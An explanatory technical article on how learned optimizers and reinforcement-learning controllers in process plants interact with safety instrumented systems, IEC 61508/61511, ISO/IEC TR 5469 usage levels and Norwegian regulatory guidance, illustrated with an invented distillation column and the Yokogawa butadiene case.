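# Learned Process Optimizers and the Independence of Plant Safety Systems

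## The protection layers of a process plant and where a learned optimizer sits

A process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, makes its products by heating, cooling, reacting and separating fluids. Many of these fluids are flammable or toxic, and many are under pressure. Plants use a series of safeguards, called protection layers, to keep the fluids from escaping and harming people. These layers include the ordinary control system, alarms that alert operators, automatic trips that shut equipment down, and relief valves that open when pressure gets too high.

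In recent years some plants have added a learned optimizer to the control layer. This software is trained on data and chooses setpoints or valve moves to improve yield, energy use or throughput. Engineers generally keep it out of the automatic trips, but it is still unclear how much that separation achieves. An optimizer with no connection to the safety system may still change how often the plant needs that system, or how well the system works when needed.

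### An example column

Distillation separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. At the bottom of a distillation column, a heat exchanger (the reboiler) uses steam to boil the liquid. The vapor rises, and a condenser at the top cools it back to liquid. Part of that liquid runs back down the column as reflux. One product leaves at the top and another at the bottom. The pressure holds steady as long as the condenser removes vapor as fast as the reboiler makes it. If the cooling fails while steam keeps flowing, vapor accumulates and the pressure climbs. If the pressure rises far enough above the column's design pressure, the column can rupture.

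Suppose such a column has a pressure controller, which adjusts condenser cooling, and a high-pressure alarm. At a set pressure above the alarm point, a trip closes the steam valve to the reboiler. At a still higher pressure, a relief valve opens and sends vapor to the flare, where it burns. The column and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

### The layers in order

*Safety Instrumented Systems*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), traces a rise in pressure through the protection layers, starting with the innermost, the process design. If the example column's shell were strong enough to withstand the highest pressure the steam could produce, overpressure from the reboiler would require no further protection. Older plants that have expanded sometimes lack this margin, and their owners may add a separate high-integrity trip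 system to compensate.

The next layer is the basic process control system (BPCS), which keeps the plant at its setpoints, the target values for pressure, temperature, level and flow. When the column's pressure drifts upward, the BPCS increases the cooling. It handles most disturbances this way, but some are too large or too sudden for it, and others come from faults in its own hardware or software. The layers outside it must therefore work even when the BPCS has failed or is itself driving the pressure up.

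If there is enough time, an alarm lets the operator step in, by cutting the steam from the control room or by sending someone to turn a valve in the field. The operator's response also tends to depend on the BPCS, since operators read the situation from its screens and act through its valves, so Lundteigen does not count the control layer and the alarm layer as fully independent. A fault that froze the column's pressure reading could disable both the controller and the alarm.

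The safety instrumented system (SIS) consists of the sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. On the example column, it has its own pressure transmitter, controller (the logic solver) and steam valve. Its designers assume that the BPCS has lost control and that no operator has corrected the problem. They also choose devices that go to the safe position when they lose power or signal. For example, a spring shuts the steam valve if the electricity fails. These devices therefore occasionally cause a shutdown when nothing is wrong with the process.

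The relief valve protects the column if the steam valve stays open anyway. The pressure in the column lifts it, so it needs no electronics or software. Norway's petroleum regulations require two independent levels of process safety, and the accompanying guideline suggests that the two levels use different technologies. Plants usually meet the requirement with an instrumented trip and a mechanical relief valve.

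If relief fails as well, the column may leak, and the remaining layers can only limit the harm. Gas and fire detectors raise the alarm, and an emergency shutdown system isolates the plant and removes sources of ignition. Dikes hold spilled liquid. Firefighting gives people more time to evacuate, and an emergency response team deals with casualties and damage to the environment.

Using several protection layers follows defense in depth, a principle from the nuclear industry that no layer, however good, should be the only thing between an upset and an accident. If layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail on the same occasion is the product of their separate chances, which quickly becomes very small as layers are added. This calculation no longer holds if there is a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables two or more things assumed to fail independently. Lundteigen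 gives the example of a plant that puts its process trips, emergency shutdown and gas detection into a single system, where a failure of the shared logic solver would disable all three. In practice, independence is a matter of degree. For example, process trips and emergency shutdown sometimes share a valve for practical reasons, but each has its own solenoid to operate it.

Not every accident starts at the innermost layer and works outward. Gas can escape through an undiscovered crack while the pressure, temperature and flow are all normal. The pressure controller, the alarm and the pressure trip then have nothing to respond to, and the gas detectors are the first to act.

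### Trips, demands and the probability of failure

A safety instrumented function (SIF), or trip, is one protective action of the SIS. The example column has one, which closes the reboiler steam valve at high pressure. The relief valve protects against the same event but is not a SIF, since it opens without any electrical or programmable technology.

A demand occurs when the plant reaches a condition in which the trip must act, and the demand rate is the number of demands per year. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry, treat a function as low-demand if it faces no more than one demand a year on average. Neither tests nor shutdowns caused by faults in the SIS count as demands. Lundteigen suspects that the committees chose the once-a-year boundary somewhat pragmatically.

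For low-demand service, the measure of reliability is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that a protective function fails when it is needed. The standards divide PFD into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | PFD in low-demand service | Average failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | one in 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | one in 100 to 1,000 demands |
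| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | one in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | one in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2, and more rarely SIL 3, because several layers share the task of reducing risk. Railway signaling needs SIL 4 because little else would prevent an accident if it failed. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that, in addition to a limit on PFD, a SIL sets requirements for hardware architecture, software development and working procedures, partly because a calculated PFD leaves out some kinds of failure.

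The same text connects PFD with accidents by a short formula:

hazardous events per year = demand rate × PFD

If the trip has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005 and faces one demand a year, it fails to stop a hazardous event about once in 200 years, not counting the relief valve. The quality of the safety instrumented system determines the PFD, but the demand rate depends largely on how the rest of the plant runs, which is what a learned optimizer changes.

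Where does a figure like 0.005 come from? The faults that matter most are dangerous and undetected: they would stop the trip from working, and nothing reveals them in normal operation. A steam valve that has stood open for months may have seized, and no one will know until something tries to close it. Plants look for such faults with a proof test, a periodic test for hidden faults in a safety function. Write λ for the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and τ for the hours between proof tests. The derivation, as Lundteigen, in *Reliability Analysis*, sets it out for a single device, begins with the probability that a fault has appeared by time t after a test:

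F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

As long as λt stays well below 0.1, this is very nearly λt. The probability then climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. A demand could come at any point in the interval, so the PFD is the average height of that line:

PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

The trip on the example column has an illustrative failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one hidden fault per century. It is tested yearly, so τ is 8,760 hours. Half the product of the failure rate and τ is 0.0048, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

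This average understates the risk late in the year. On the day before the test, the chance that the trip will not work is close to 0.01. Testing every two years would double the PFD and leave it barely inside the SIL 2 band. The formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the test finds every fault and that repair leaves the equipment as good as new.

The rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ is a favorable assumption because it has to cover the whole channel, from transmitter to valve, and the trip fails if any part fails. In a worked example, Lundteigen gives a sensor a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a logic solver 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a valve 3 × 10⁻⁶. A single channel built from those parts, with the same yearly test, would have a PFD of about 0.018 and reach only SIL 1, mostly because of the valve.

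### Where the optimizer acts

A plant's control system also has layers, and *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual hierarchy. An optimization layer calculates the most profitable operating point from prices and plant measurements. A supervisory layer steers the plant toward that point, usually with model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to plan its moves. A regulatory layer carries out those moves at the valves within seconds and counteracts fast disturbances. Machine learning can supply models to any of these layers or replace parts of them, so "adding a learned optimizer" can mean several different things.

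In the least intrusive arrangement, the optimizer only advises operators. In November 2026 the chemical company Evonik described one such system, COMPAS, in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Its developers simulated more than one million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Operators see recommendations on a dashboard and decide whether to follow them. In its first applications, which include separating 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons, steam consumption per unit of product fell by around six percent.

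An optimizer can also write setpoints to the BPCS. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this conventional two-layer structure, in which the upper layer computes an optimum and passes it as a target to an ordinary feedback controller, typically a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. On the example column, the optimizer might raise the steam flow setpoint, and the flow controller would then adjust the valve to reach it.

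In the most direct arrangement, the optimizer replaces a valve's feedback controller and sets the valve position itself. A poor valve move then reaches the process at once unless someone has put limits around the optimizer. In the less direct arrangements, a person can reject a poor recommendation, and a poor setpoint still goes through a controller whose range engineers can restrict.

None of these arrangements alters the trip logic. The SIS on the example column reads its own transmitter and closes its own valve, whatever the optimizer does with the steam. A learned component inside the SIF could affect the trip, but Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, foresee this placement only in rare cases, and existing standards do not fully cover it.

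### Why the best operating point lies at a limit

Any optimizer tends to move a plant toward its limits. Control engineers call a limit an active constraint when the plant should run exactly at that limit, under current conditions, to minimize cost. In *Active Constraint Regions for Optimal Operation of Distillation Columns*, Jacobsen and Skogestad use a simulated column to work out why this happens. The top product must be at least 95 percent pure and the bottom product at least 99 percent. The flow of vapor from the reboiler cannot exceed about 4 moles per second. The top product sells for twice the price of the feed.

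Buyers pay no more for a top product of 97 percent purity than for one of 95, so extra purity uses more steam without raising revenue. The best top purity is therefore always exactly 95 percent, a rule known as "avoid product giveaway". The bottom product, however, is worth purifying beyond its specification when energy is cheap, because boiling harder recovers more of the valuable component that would otherwise leave with it. The best vapor flow increases with the feed, and at the lowest energy price in the study it reaches its maximum at a feed of 1.233 moles per second. At 1.435 moles per second, the column is at both purity limits and the vapor flow limit, and can take no more feed.

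The most profitable operating point often lies at a limit because more feed, more recovery or less steam usually keeps raising profit until the plant reaches one. This is not always the case. When Jacobsen and Skogestad let the price of the top product rise with its purity, they found a region where no limit was active.

Their analysis also uses the Lagrange multiplier of a constraint to measure how much profit the plant gives up by backing off from it. For the vapor limit, the multiplier rises only very slowly until the feed reaches about 1.37 moles per second. Up to that point, a plant can keep some distance from the limit with little loss of profit, so the incentive to use up the margin comes mainly when the column is nearly full.

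Operating at a limit is harder than computing the limit. In a worked example from *ARRTOC* (2023), a method for making optimization robust to disturbances, the best operating point lies where limits on composition, liquid level and pressure meet, so disturbances and measurement noise make it difficult to stay within all three.

Little of this is specific to machine learning. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) traces the importance of active constraints back to work from 1970, and simple selector logic can follow them without a learned model. A learned optimizer can add the ability to quickly find the limit where people used to leave a margin. Evonik writes that plants like its own have traditionally run with margins on product quality, which uses more energy, and COMPAS looks for the point where specification and energy use balance.

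Many such limits have nothing to do with safety. A batch of product at 94.9 percent purity, for example, is a commercial problem. The vapor limit does affect safety, because the steam that produces the vapor also raises the pressure when cooling fails. If the example column loses its cooling water while running at full boil, the pressure climbs faster than it would at a lower boiling rate, and the operator has less time to respond to the alarm.

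### Reinforcement learning on a butadiene column

The best-documented case of a learned optimizer moving valves directly is in distillation. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, purifies butadiene at its plant in Yokkaichi. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators at one column were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not solved the problem. The company and its control-system supplier, Yokogawa, used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to control the valves, which learns by trial and error which actions score best. According to Yokogawa (2022), it developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) in 2018.

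The algorithm learned by trial and error on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the equipment on which the plant's BPCS runs. After that, the algorithm controlled the valves itself. From January 17 to February 21, 2022, it ran for 840 hours with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. It later handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C while using about 40 percent less steam than manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of operation, and the plant reports that it has now worked for more than four years without a problem traceable to the model.

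Rule-based limits restricted what the algorithm could do, the existing DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active along with the other safety systems, and operators could switch the algorithm off and return to normal control. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that the model "was never the only safety barrier". Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* also cited the plant's safety instrumentation as a reason they had not worried.

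According to the same interview, operators telephoned a colleague several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the algorithm, because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The staff say that they are now at ease with it and have learned from it. Still, operator intervention is one of the protection layers, and an operator who cannot tell an ingenious move from a faulty one is less able to intervene.

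Yokogawa has since applied the approach at a larger site, the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated agents that directly control acid gas removal at the plant. There too, the developers first trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions would apply. In early results, the use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas, fell by 10 to 15 percent.

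Most of what is known about Yokkaichi comes from the supplier, Yokogawa, and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The claims about steam and uptime are specific, and four years of routine use is hard to dismiss. But neither that article nor Yokogawa's interview reports how often alarms or interlocks acted before and after the algorithm took over, so it is unclear whether they have acted more often or less often since 2022.

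## What the safety standards allow inside a safety function

At Yokkaichi the learning algorithm works outside the safety instrumented system, and conventional interlocks back it up. An engineer could in principle put a learned component inside that system. On the example column, a neural network could replace the fixed pressure limit and determine when the steam valve closes. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 make this hard, mainly through their requirements for all safety software rather than through an outright ban.

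### Two standards, and a specification written first

Industry committees build their own standards, such as IEC 61511, on the general standard, IEC 61508. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the first part of the next edition of IEC 61508, gives this as the standard's main goal, and its second goal as guiding designers in industries that have no standard of their own. Slides that Lundteigen prepared for ISA SafeSec (2024), an industry event, assign IEC 61511 to the process industry and IEC 61508 to product development. The manufacturer of a logic solver therefore works to IEC 61508, while the company that combines a transmitter, a logic solver and a valve into the column's pressure trip works to IEC 61511.

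A plant that wanted a learned trip would soon have to return to IEC 61508, however. The first part of IEC 61511 (2016, amended 2017) classifies programming languages by how much freedom they give the programmer. With a fixed program language, the user only sets parameters, such as the range of a transmitter. A limited variability language, such as ladder logic or function blocks, lets the user combine ready-made functions. A full variability language, such as C, allows almost anything, and IEC 61511 refers anyone who writes a safety application in one to IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard. Neural networks usually run on libraries written in full variability languages. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems that the Bureau of Indian Standards also publishes unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives C++ libraries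 as its example.

IEC 61511 accepts two kinds of evidence for a device. Either the manufacturer developed it to IEC 61508, or the plant can show enough good experience with it in similar service, which the standard calls prior use. Prior use is unpromising for a learned component, because years of experience with one version are weak evidence about the next retrained version. IEC 61511 has no method of its own for assessing such a component. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards generally do not cover AI, and some forbid it.

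Both standards also assume that engineers specify what a safety function must do before anyone writes its software. Engineers first analyze the hazards, then decide how much each protective system must reduce the risk, then specify each function. IEC's draft of part 3 likewise puts the software safety requirements first, then a plan for validating them, then the design. For the column, the specification might require the steam valve to close within a stated number of seconds after the pressure reaches the trip point. A tester can feed in a rising pressure signal and time the valve.

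The standards require this order because of how software fails. A valve seizes at random, and its failure rate goes into the formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Software does not wear out. A mistake in it is a systematic failure, present from the first day and repeated whenever the same conditions arise. According to IEC's draft, nobody can in general put a probability on such failures, but developers may still claim the target failure rate if they have met all of the standard's requirements. A safety integrity level (SIL) for software is therefore largely a claim about how people developed it: what they specified, how they reviewed it, and which test corresponds to which requirement.

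A learned component offers much less of this evidence. The developers of a learned trip could specify the result they wanted, such as the steam valve closing before the relief valve has to open, but they would not write the rule that achieves it, because training would derive that rule from plant records. Those records would hold thousands of ordinary days and perhaps two or three losses of cooling. A trip exists to handle such rare events, and TR 5469 warns that repeated training on common cases can pull a model away from rare but real ones.

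### The row on artificial intelligence in table A.2

Engineers who say that IEC 61508 rules out AI are usually referring to one row of Table A.2 in IEC 61508-3:2010, which lists techniques for software architecture, such as error-detecting codes and retrying a failed operation. The row is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer may still use a technique with that rating, but has to justify the choice during safety planning and agree it with the assessor.

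Fault correction is a narrow use of AI. An example would be a learned model that estimated the column's true pressure from nearby temperatures after the pressure transmitter froze, so that the trip could go on working. A network that read healthy transmitters and determined when to close the valve would not be fault correction, and the row does not mention that use. The standard's description of the technique, in clause C.3.9 of part 7, is even positive, stating that AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system".

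People commonly read the row without the second half of its title. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by the chip maker Analog Devices, also quotes clause C.3.9 and gives the guidance as no AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) goes further and says IEC 61508 practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures, such as software that lowers the carbon emissions of coal-fired power plants. That greatly overstates the standard's scope. IEC 61508-3 applies to software that forms part of a safety-related system or helps to develop one, and a program that tunes combustion for lower emissions normally does neither. The same is true of the column's optimizer. The text of the standard does not require plants to keep such programs out, even if caution about it has had that effect.

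In the European software standard for railways, the corresponding table has a general entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", with no mention of fault correction. Readers seem to have applied even this table too widely. A draft amendment to *Railway Applications* would add a reminder that the table mainly concerns the architecture of safety-related functions, and would give examples of AI in areas that are not critical to safety.

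Under the narrower reading of table A.2, a learned trip that falls outside the row on fault correction must still meet every other requirement for safety software, and most current machine learning cannot. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, observes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not cope with "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyze, and that judging safety software by statistical testing instead remains controversial. The slogan "no AI above SIL 1" is therefore roughly right about a neural network in a SIL 2 trip, but for the wrong reason. It is too lenient at SIL 1, where developers must still write a specification and verify the software against it even though the row has no rating at that level. For simple models the slogan is too strict, because an engineer can check a linear formula with four coefficients line by line, whether a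 person or an algorithm chose the coefficients.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC has been revising the 2010 edition, and the revision addresses AI through its scope clause. The 2025 draft of part 1 mostly avoids the term "AI" and refers to "software technology classes", which it takes from TR 5469. Class I is software that developers can build and review with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no adequate methods are known. Under the draft, IEC 61508 applies to class I software without additions, and to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope clause does not cover class III.

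A note in the same draft makes one exception for hardware by allowing the concept of a SIL to apply to a processor that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore sell a processor with a valid SIL rating for running neural networks, but the rating would not be evidence about the networks themselves.

The drafts of the different parts did not quite agree. The scope of part 3, in the version that BSI, the British standards body, posted for comment, contains a garbled sentence that appears to include class II and class III alongside class I without any condition. Read literally, it would have extended part 3, which covers software, to systems that part 1 left out. This looks more like an editing error than a policy, but a software developer would turn to part 3 first.

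Voting on the final drafts of parts 1 and 3 closed on November 13, 2026. IEC had not published either part by the middle of that month, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the new edition in early 2027, so the 2010 edition and its table A.2 remain in force. IEC's summary of the final part 1 still describes the change on AI as a clarification of scope, with references to outside guidance. The summary for part 3 does not list AI among the changes, but it does mention that the 2010 edition's guidance on "data driven systems" now has a separate annex. The term appears to mean conventional software that takes its behavior from application data, such as a table of set pressures, rather than machine learning.

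Much therefore depends on TS 22440, which is to have three parts. The German standards body lists part 1 as requirements and part 2 as guidance, and part 3 will contain application examples. ISO and IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. Comments on a committee draft of part 3, an early stage that requires further approval, closed in April 2026. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) still described TS 22440 as under development in October. If IEC publishes the third edition before TS 22440 and keeps the wording of the 2025 draft, the third edition will cover class II software on a condition that no developer can yet meet.

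The change would reach process plants even later. IEC 61511 is a separate standard with its own revision cycle, and plant engineers will keep using the 2016 edition until a new one replaces it. Manufacturers of transmitters and logic solvers will probably work with the new rules first, because they develop their products directly to IEC 61508.

### Technology classes and usage levels in TR 5469

Until TS 22440 appears, TR 5469 is the main international guidance on AI in safety functions. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but Ladkin points out that courts and other bodies tend to treat even IEC's informative documents as descriptions of accepted practice. TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The example column belongs to the last group.

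The report classifies an application along two axes. One is the technology class, which depends on whether people can understand and verify the software. A linear function whose parameters an engineer set by hand is class I. A model with learned parameters can also be class I if engineers analyze and verify them afterward. A deep neural network is more likely to be class II or III, because its parameters are too numerous and interdependent to check one by one. A single product can contain several classes. For example, the libraries that run a network may be class I while the trained network is class II or III.

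The other axis, usage level, describes how close the AI comes to the safety function. The examples in this table are illustrations based on the column.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A network that determines when the steam valve closes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model inside the trip that checks its transmitter for faults |
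| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases for the trip logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Software that changes how often the pressure reaches the trip point |
| D | Outside the safety function and, through segregation and behavior control, without effect on it | A program that writes energy reports from copied data |

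The report's recommendations depend on both class and level. For class I software, developers can apply existing safety standards at every level. For class II at levels A1 to C, they apply the same concepts and add measures such as extra verification and testing. For class III at levels A1 to C, according to the report, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. At level D, existing standards suffice for all three classes, since the safety function does not depend on the AI.

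The combined table also limits when a model may learn. At levels A1 to C it may learn only offline, during development, while at level D it may also keep learning in use. The concern, according to the introduction to TR 5469, is that a model that keeps improving gradually moves away from the behavior that people tested. A later passage is less strict and calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses a self-changing system at levels A to C. That passage is hard to reconcile with the table, and a cautious developer would follow the table.

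### Classifying the column's optimizer

The column's optimizer is not part of the trip, so it belongs to either level C or level D. TR 5469 points strongly to level C, because its only example of that level is AI that makes demands on a safety system more or less frequent. An optimizer that raises the steam flow can do this. If it increased demands from one a year to two, the trip, at its illustrative PFD of 0.005, would fail to stop a hazardous event about once in 100 years instead of once in 200, even though none of its components had changed.

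So the optimizer is at level C unless its owners can show otherwise. This holds whether it writes setpoints or moves valves, and probably also if it only advises operators who usually take the advice. Its technology class depends on how the developers built it. A linear model with a handful of coefficients could be class I, while a deep reinforcement-learning controller would be class II at best. In either case, the limit on learning applies. It allows an algorithm to learn on a simulator and then run with fixed parameters, as many reinforcement-learning controllers do, but not to explore on the live column.

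According to the table, no adequate methods are known for a class III optimizer at level C, just as none are known for a class III network inside the trip. Yet the report's own notes describe some AI at level C as extra risk reduction whose failure is not critical. A bad optimizer backed by a working trip is less dangerous than a bad trip, but the table does not distinguish between them.

This gives developers a strong reason to claim level D, which requires both segregation and behavior control. The column's trip has separate hardware, which largely provides segregation. Behavior control is harder because the plant would need to limit the optimizer, as in the supervisory architectures TR 5469 describes, and show that within those limits the pressure reaches the trip point no more often than before. An optimizer meant to run the column closer to its vapor limit may not meet that condition.

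In practice, specialists draw the line less strictly. Flehmig and colleagues designed a system to support operators while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a confined space on board, one model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and a second forecasts how the gas will spread, with a range of uncertainty. Operators can then act before the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, which triggers a conventional automatic emergency shutdown. The designers classify the AI as level D because the shutdown system has its own logic and works regardless of the forecasts.

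By the wording of TR 5469, level C seems the better fit. The system is meant to let operators avoid the shutdown, which means lowering the demand rate, and the report's example covers decreases in that rate as well as increases. The models can also take their input from the same sensors as the shutdown system. Flehmig and colleagues argue that faults in the components that check the AI's inputs and monitor its behavior might cause unnecessary action but would not compromise safety. That is fair for the shutdown logic, but a wrongly reassuring forecast could lead operators to wait, and the shutdown system would then have to respond to a demand they might have prevented. The classification matters in practice because the models could keep learning in service under level D but not under level C.

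### Ladkin's objection about feedback control

Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, doubts that TR 5469 fits learned controllers at all. In the passage he quotes, an AI system consists of a model and an algorithm. The model holds the knowledge, and the algorithm queries it to produce, for example, a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle. The algorithm is ordinary software, like a library or a compiler, and existing safety standards can deal with it.

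Ladkin contrasts this with adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself as conditions change. His main example is a modified F-15 that NASA flew in the early 2000s, in which a neural network helped the pilot keep control when some of the aircraft's control surfaces were not working. Sensors observed the aircraft and its surroundings, a model combined their data, and the controller used the result to command the actuators. The sensors then picked up the aircraft's response. The controller contains the neural network and outputs commands rather than predictions. A wrong command can cause harm directly, so nobody could treat the controller as a neutral library. He concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the functional safety of adaptive controllers.

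Part of this objection depends on wording that is not in the published report. Ladkin refers at one point to "the draft TR", so his quotations may come from a draft. The published text divides an AI system into a model and its parameters. Training produces the parameters, which contain the knowledge about the application, and the model computes an output from them and the inputs. A learned controller fits this description because the network is the model, its weights are the parameters, and the valve position is the output. The text mentions prediction only as an example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges.

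His point about feedback is stronger. TR 5469 describes the making of an AI system in three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it, and processing inputs into outputs. A note under the description says the diagram omits the feedback loops of systems that are tightly bound into decisions or that change the real-world situation. The column's optimizer is such a system, because when it raises the steam flow, the pressure and temperatures change, and it takes those changes as its next inputs. Testing it on last year's plant data shows how its outputs compare with what the operators did, but not how the column would have behaved under its control. Small errors that look harmless in the recorded data can accumulate once each one affects the next measurement.

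None of this changes the optimizer's usage level, which depends on its relation to the trip and not on its internal design. The gap appears when the developers of a class II optimizer at level C have to decide what evidence is sufficient. TR 5469 derives these acceptance criteria from the three stages, and for a controller the developers would need to add criteria for the closed loop. Ladkin suggests that an adaptive controller should be accurate on all inputs within its operating envelope. Nobody could check this case by case for a column with dozens of measurements, so in practice the developers would have to run very large numbers of simulations, and the evidence would be only as reliable as the simulator.

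### The Norwegian regulator's letter

While the standards committees worked on classes and levels, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, relied on its existing rules. In May 2025 it wrote to operators, rig owners and onshore facilities to explain how those rules apply to AI. *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) creates no new requirements. The regulations state what a system must achieve and do not prescribe a technology, so Havtil considers AI already covered.

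According to the letter, offshore fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems must each be able to work independently of other systems, even if a company builds AI into them. A more general rule requires sufficient independence between barriers wherever a plant needs more than one, and AI that forms part of a barrier must meet the same requirements for reliability, integrity and robustness as any other part. The general rule is the relevant one for an onshore column, since the regulations that name the three systems apply only offshore.

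Havtil does not forbid AI in safety systems, but it puts the burden of proof on the company. It says that the knowledge available for decisions about AI in safety-related systems is limited, that the technology is often not documented well enough or reliable enough, and that the precautionary principle must therefore apply. Companies have to test AI under failures and accident conditions as well as in normal operation. They also have to maintain it, including checking for biases that develop in a model over time. Havtil also says that in its audits it often meets decision-makers who are not very familiar with how the rules apply to AI.

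The letter also covers AI that is not part of any barrier. It notes that AI in planning, operations and decision support can affect safety indirectly, and cites the general duty to reduce risk. Under that duty, companies must choose solutions that make AI less likely to contribute to failures and accidents. Where they know too little about the effects, they must choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. A Norwegian operator of the example column would therefore have to examine how the optimizer affects the frequency of pressure upsets, even if the optimizer had no connection to the trip. The letter sets no limit on how much that frequency may increase.

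## Machine learning for diagnosing and testing safety trips

Machine learning can also help plants maintain a trip without controlling when it acts. On the example column, the pressure transmitter and steam valve are rarely exercised between demands, so engineers find hidden faults mainly through the yearly proof test. A model that detected a seizing valve in March, nine months before the test, would make the trip more reliable. Engineers might also be tempted to test less often, because a full test usually interrupts production.

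### Detecting worn valves and faulty transmitters

According to Valve Magazine (2025), emergency shutdown valves account for more than half of recorded failures in safety instrumented systems, because they collect deposits and corrode while standing still. Much of the research, however, concerns valves that move constantly. Promsricha, Chatpattanasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Framework for Real Time Detection and Early Prediction*, studied stiction, the friction that makes a valve stick and then jump, in one flow control valve at a refinery. They used a year of minute-by-minute records of the controller's output and the resulting flow. When a valve sticks, the controller's output ramps up until the valve slips, and the flow swings around its setpoint.

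The most accurate of the three neural networks they trained was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type designed for sequences, which predicted stiction up to four hours ahead. They set 70 percent accuracy as the minimum for practical use, and five earlier methods they list for real plant data reached 62 to 78 percent. These figures are hard to apply to a trip for two reasons. The labels came from a rule comparing the slopes of the two signals, so accuracy here means agreement with that rule and not with an inspection of the valve. In addition, a steam valve that stands open for months produces no such pattern.

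A single accuracy figure does not show how many faults a model misses. *Detection and Classification of Internal Leakage in Hydraulic Cylinders* (2025), for example, reports that an LSTM identified leaks with 95.81 percent accuracy. *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2025) reports missed faults and false alarms separately. Its model classified a pump's vibration as normal, overpressure or cavitation (vapor bubbles in the liquid). The model missed no faults in the test set, but it reported overpressure in 3.9 percent of the samples that had none.

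Even that error rate would probably make technicians stop responding to the model's alarms. A model that checked the example column's trip once a day and was wrong 3.9 percent of the time would raise about 14 false alarms a year, while the trip develops one real hidden fault per century.

The pump model also estimated pressure from vibration. After smoothing, its average error was about 0.4 bar, or roughly 2.5 percent, compared with the 0.15 to 1 percent that the study lists for industrial pressure instruments. An estimate like this could reveal a frozen transmitter, but probably not one that had drifted slightly. The refinery's database omits values that have not changed, and Promsricha and colleagues filled the gaps with the last recorded value. In data prepared this way, even a frozen transmitter can look the same as a steady process.

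Large datasets may contain very few failures. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) trained models on 1,287 vibration records from a dairy plant, but all the records came from two rotary valves, one worn out and one new. A model can tell those two valves apart without having learned to recognize wear in a third.

### Partial-stroke tests and proof-test coverage

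A partial-stroke test moves an idle valve a short distance and back, so the plant can keep running. Valmet's *Plant diagnostic technology that overcomes the uptime–safety dilemma, evolving into predictive maintenance* describes a device that records valve position, actuator pressure, response time and load during the movement. If the valve needs more force to start moving than it did a year ago, friction has probably increased. An engineer can see this by comparing the records from the two tests, and a model could do the same for hundreds of valves. But no analysis of these records can show whether the valve would have closed completely.

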